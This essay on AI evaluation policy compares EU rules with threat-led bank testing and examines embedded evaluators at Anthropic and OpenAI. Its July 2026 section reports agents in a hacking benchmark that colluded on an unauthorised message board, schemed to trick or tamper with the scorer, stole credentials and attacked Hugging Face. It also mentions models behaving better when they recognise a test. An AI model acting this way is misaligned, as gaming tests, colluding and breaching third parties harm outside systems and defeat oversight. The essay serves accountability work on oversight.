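By August 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were not on the list. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have models advanced enough to be covered by it.

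Companies that don't sign the code must still obey the AI Act and show compliance in some other way. Under the act as adopted in 2024, the duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began a year later. The Commission's page on the code doesn't report whether any signatory has kept its commitments, including whether it gave its evaluators enough time or used one of the exemptions.

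### Whether to copy the banks

| | Threat-led test of a bank | Evaluation under the AI code |
|---|---|---|
| Who describes the attacker | An outside intelligence provider, whose report the supervisor approves | The company |
| Who tests | Outsiders, or approved in-house testers at less important institutions | In-house staff and independent outsiders, unless an exemption applies |
| Who checks the testers' qualifications | The bank, then the supervisor, who can reject them | The company |
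| Time | At least 12 weeks of live attack | Enough for the task, for example 20 business days |
| Frequency | Usually every three years | Before each model goes on the market |
| Who learns the findings | The bank and its supervisor | The company, which reports to the AI Office. Evaluators may publish what they find after release |

The banking model would make it harder for an AI company to choose a weak attacker and then announce that it had passed a red-team test, because someone outside the company would describe the attacker and a public authority would approve the description before testing began. The supervisor would also see the repair plan. That would help with a problem the Belfer Center found, which is that companies seldom publicly link a fix to an outside finding. The banking model's 12 weeks is also three times as long as the period in the code's example.

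The banking rules also let a bank show its supervisor weaknesses that it couldn't safely publish, so the bank can keep them from the public without being left to judge itself. The same arrangement would suit an AI company that hasn't yet fixed a dangerous jailbreak, although the public would have to trust the supervisor.

DORA accepts a formal code of conduct instead of a certificate, so the lack of accredited AI testers need not rule out similar requirements for AI. AI evaluators could write such a code, and the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on payment and conflicts of interest is a start. Finding enough experienced people would be much harder. If every AI red team needed five earlier assignments and a different firm had to do each test, a developer might soon run out of teams that include virologists. The AI Office would also need more experts. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting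 of the safety chapter wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that the EU's normal hiring methods would lose the best candidates to bodies such as UK AISI.

Banks can also draw on a long record of real attacks. AI developers have much less evidence about biological weapons, and even less about misaligned AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes the frameworks for anticipating misuse of advanced AI as immature, and finds that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. The rules allow banks to base only one of their chosen scenarios on a threat that the intelligence doesn't support. An AI developer under the same limit would have to leave out some of the most serious dangers or claim evidence that doesn't exist.

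The banking timetable is also too slow for new AI models. If a bank takes the full time allowed for each step and the live attack lasts the minimum 12 weeks, the process takes about 14 months, not counting the supervisor's own reviews. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in about 13 months. A test every three years would miss whole generations of models.

These objections are much weaker for the theft of model weights. At an AI company, as at a bank, a thief has to get past employees, passwords and locked doors, and security firms already imitate such attacks. The company's defences also change more slowly than its models. The EU could therefore require secret threat-led tests of AI developers' security every year or two, with an attacker that the AI Office has approved. The non-state threat in the code could be the minimum, and testers imitating a state could start with a leg-up.

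For misuse, the EU could begin by adopting a smaller part of the system for testing banks. Some financial authorities publish a general description of the threats to their country's financial sector, which intelligence providers use as a starting point. The AI Office could do the same for AI, with a few attacker profiles that every developer has to test against, such as a novice with a science degree or a criminal group able to retrain an open-weight model. Companies could add others. The profiles would involve some guesswork, but the guesses would be public, and results from different companies would be easier to compare.

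## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, while trying to pass a hacking test. No user had asked for the attack, and no person meant any harm.

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, or flag, as proof. METR later investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that one agent decided on 8 July that it couldn't solve its exercise honestly, and set up an unauthorised message board. The agents were supposed to be working separately, but more than 50 posted on the board within a few hours. They soon found a way to cheat that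 worked across the exercises.

The agents went further because they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail any agent that had obviously cheated. The investigators read the agents' reasoning and found that the most common motive for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked, so they could trick it or tamper with it. Other agents wanted solutions to particular exercises, or login details and computing resources to share. One agent found credentials for Hugging Face and later worked out how to get files it had no right to see. Within hours, hundreds of others were using its method. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

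The number of agents is close to the 1,000 people in RAND's description of an OC5 operation, but the agents had days rather than years and were much less varied than a team of specialists. The main model was an internal one, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity. The group was closer to hundreds of copies of one attacker, all with the same blind spots, including the mistake about the scorer.

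The motive is the hardest part to fit into an ordinary threat profile. A red team that starts by asking who might want to hurt Hugging Face would never think of an agent trying to get a better test score. The team would have to ask what a very persistent model does when it gets a task it can't solve. UK AISI came close to testing this when it gave GPT-6 Astra hard exercises and an internet connection that seemed to be on by accident.

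OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. METR and Redwood took no payment. Their agreement with OpenAI covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. It excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the company's plans to prevent another one. OpenAI also wrote its own report, which the investigators didn't see before publication and had no mandate to check.

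The choice of dates also limited the investigation. Nearly all its data came from the week of 7 to 13 July, which OpenAI had defined as the period of the incident. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. The investigation is therefore good evidence about why the agents attacked, but it can't explain why the boards had survived for two months.

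### Why testing the finished model is too late

After testing GPT-5, METR warned that a test just before release can come too late. The main model in the July attack was still internal, so such a test would have come after the damage. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same argument about the incident. It adds that much of the risk depends on the company rather than the model. A tester who can only send prompts can't find out whether the company watches every copy it runs, or what the staff do when one misbehaves. It also argues that a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, as Apollo suspected of Astra.

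Apollo has been working towards becoming an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The incident still supports the conclusion, at least on timing, but is weaker evidence that outsiders would have caught the problem. OpenAI's employees already had more access than any evaluator was likely to get, and the agents still attacked. Embedded evaluators would have no product to ship, but they would need time and some idea of where to look.

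METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, shows how little information outsiders had under the older arrangement. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few of its own tests during ten working days of API access. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final version.

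Insiders can learn simpler things too. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) points out how useful it was for METR to know the date most of Anthropic's staff got a new model. An outsider who follows only public launches may think the company is still using the previous generation.

### The terms at each company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

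Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun bringing in independent evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to account for its decisions in public but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see this information and then publish their evidence and conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work. They have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto a report, as Boero (2026) notes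 in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The company also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which introduced Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each has its own agreement. The fullest public account is *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave. Transluce's terms differ considerably from METR's at Anthropic.

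| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuing, under Amodei's commitment | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Access | Nearly the same as Anthropic's risk assessment team | A handful of models and their reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
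| Pay | None, but free use of Claude | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Equipment | Anthropic's devices and workspace | OpenAI's devices and workspace |
| Limits on publication | Redactions, but no veto | Redactions, and no results about internal-only models |

In a case like the one in July, Transluce might find that an internal-only model was preparing to attack another company. The ban on publishing results about such models would keep that finding out of its public report, but Transluce would still send the full version to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes to that committee, and it plans to publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

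Apollo has more people and more time, with a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It wants to know whether training rewards models for working against their developers, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

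METR's task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and it can set its own priorities within that run. METR had already examined how OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their internal agents, and it reports weaknesses at both.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, fits the word "evaluator" least well. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

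Mowshowitz approves of the four choices but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce likewise describes its own pilot as not comparable to "employee-like" access.

Companies have security reasons for making evaluators work on site with company equipment. Attackers have already tried to reach restricted models through outside evaluators, and in August METR disclosed two incidents of its own. Somebody stole a key that gave access to public models, and attackers later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But using the company's equipment could, in principle, let the company see what its evaluators are examining.

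### Talking to the staff

Evaluators can use documents and transcripts to answer the questions they think to ask. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators notice what they have missed. She criticised OpenAI because only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to staff, and none could read Slack, which employees use to message one another.

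Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

Formal confirmation protects readers from office rumours and from employees' mistakes about how a system works. But the requirement to involve OpenAI will discourage the employees who don't trust their managers with a concern from raising it with an outsider. An engineer who believes that a team ignored warnings about a model, for example, would know that the company would hear about the conversation, perhaps before it had properly begun.

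OpenAI has also dismissed three researchers accused of sharing confidential information with METR, and the dismissals are in dispute. A company needs some way to enforce confidentiality, since it would otherwise have good reason to show evaluators less. An employee who passes on secrets informally also bypasses limits the company and the evaluator agreed on. But staff who see colleagues lose their jobs over contact with an evaluator may say less to the next one, even in an approved conversation.

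OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. Her description may well be true of the models, but it doesn't address Von Arx's point about conversations.

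### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR's 5 November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the best test so far of what an evaluator with deep access can tell the public. It concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models do most of the work of building their successors, dangerous abilities could appear sooner than safeguards against them.

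According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. At 40 hours a week, that comes to roughly 1,100 hours. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal figures on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it had expected. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

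Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Across that range, a year would bring as much progress as about 16 months to three years did at the old rate, a difference that matters to a government deciding how quickly to act.

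A combined score from many benchmarks gave a figure of 1.9, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's staff also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, but called this judgement very uncertain.

Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the cuts were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say where a redaction mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the redacted material was difficult to describe without revealing it.

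Readers can still infer that Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing its main conclusion, even though that conclusion went further than the company had gone publicly. Anthropic's August risk report had described the research speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence was literally consistent with the estimate but made it sound lower, and readers learned this only because an outsider had seen both versions.

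Readers also know how uncertain METR is, and that the uncertainty comes partly from the evidence itself. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure about it too. This makes the redactions a bigger problem. Readers could reasonably take METR's word for a single clear measurement, but another competent team might come to a different conclusion from ambiguous evidence, and no outside team can examine it. METR itself said that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

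Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a better reason than embarrassment, and it also concerns safety, since publishing methods for faster AI research might speed up everyone. But it will apply to almost any good evidence on this subject, because a method that makes research faster remains a trade secret for as long as it works, unlike a jailbreak, which a company can fix and then let the tester publish.

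METR had less trouble with an earlier exercise on misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it points out. The subject probably explains the difference, since a company can describe an agent's misbehaviour without telling competitors much about how to build a better model.

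A second evaluator could reduce the problem without publishing any secrets. If two teams read the same evidence separately and both arrive at a figure near two, readers have more reason to believe it. If one team says 1.3 and the other says 3, readers learn that the evidence can't settle the question.

### What evaluators asked for in September

Many researchers had set out their terms before either company announced its own. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with more than 100 signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They asked for five things:

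- Evaluators should control their own reports and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make rewards depend on the findings.
- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with its staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and findings, and able to speak directly to the company's board. Redaction should be time-limited and protect only critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety.
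- Companies should not retaliate, for example by suing. Evaluators should have funding that would survive an unflattering report.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations, with exceptions for customers' data.

METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to meeting the last condition, and OpenAI's list of approved staff clearly falls short of it. OpenAI did better on variety by starting with four organisations. Goodfire may not meet the first condition if its work is as close to an ordinary contract as Mowshowitz thinks.

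The letter doesn't settle the argument over Anthropic's redactions, because it allows companies to protect critical intellectual property. Anthropic could say that methods for faster research count as such property. The signatories could reply that the condition calls for public release of evidence, and that an exception covering most of the important evidence would defeat that purpose. The wording supports either reading, so the next version needs a way to decide such cases, for instance review by an outsider trusted by both sides who can see the disputed passages.

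Several signatories are from Transluce, including its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt. Two months later, Transluce accepted terms from OpenAI that don't meet the letter's conditions on access. Transluce treats the pilot as a first step and has been open about its limits. Evaluators who insist on every condition may get no access at all, but a company that can find partners on weaker terms has little reason to offer better ones.

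### Friends, funding and the right to end the arrangement

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison and concludes without qualification that METR is not a meaningful check.

The first complaint is that METR is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside. Disclosing these ties lets readers allow for the problem but doesn't remove it. An evaluator who expects to have dinner with the head of a team may describe the team's mistakes more gently, even without changing any of the results.

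Gyges is also suspicious of the money. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a great deal. It also recently received a $10 million grant from a RAND programme that had received money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. But METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. If that sum includes the $10 million, the grant is about a seventh of it, and METR could carry on without it. Free use of the models would be harder to replace, because only Anthropic can supply its own unreleased systems.

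Another weakness is METR's size. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges concludes that METR couldn't even record what Anthropic does, let alone restrain it. That is right for the company as a whole, but METR can answer one question well without watching everything. The November assessment took fewer hours than the smallest outside team must spend attacking a European bank, and METR still found the difference between Anthropic's public and private estimates.

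METR's record is the best evidence against the charge that it goes easy on Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of the company's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The conclusion relied on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. In November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

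In both reviews, however, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. A company can tolerate an evaluator who criticises its reasoning but accepts its conclusion. Nobody has yet seen what Anthropic would do if METR concluded that the risk was high and the company should stop using a model.

The comparison with banks fails most clearly here, because Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Anthropic has a reason not to do so, since METR could announce that it had lost access and people would ask why. That threat works best while the public is paying attention, as it was after the Hugging Face attack. It works less well against small restrictions, such as a slow answer or a declined request, which an evaluator may not think worth a public dispute. METR has also denied in the past that it audits companies or provides meaningful oversight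 of them, so Amodei's comparison gives METR a larger role than it has claimed.

### Verifiers with a licence

Proposals for independent verification organisations are meant to take some of these decisions away from the company. A government would license private bodies to check AI developers, and could withdraw the licence of any that did this badly. A developer that needed a certificate from such a body would have to admit the body's staff on government-approved terms, and would lose the certificate if it threw them out.

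A licence would make access harder to revoke, but developers who could choose among several licensed bodies might still favour the most lenient, the same problem as with Gujarat's pollution auditors. To prevent this, the government would have to assign the verifiers or check their work, and it would need its own experts to do either.

A regulator could help more with confidentiality. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other AI developers, and a regulator isn't one of them. As under the European banking rules, the regulator could see the full evidence while the public got only the conclusion. The public still couldn't check METR's figure of two, but someone with no stake in Anthropic or METR could. The regulator would need to protect the material well, because one office holding every leading developer's research secrets would be an obvious target for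 a foreign intelligence service.
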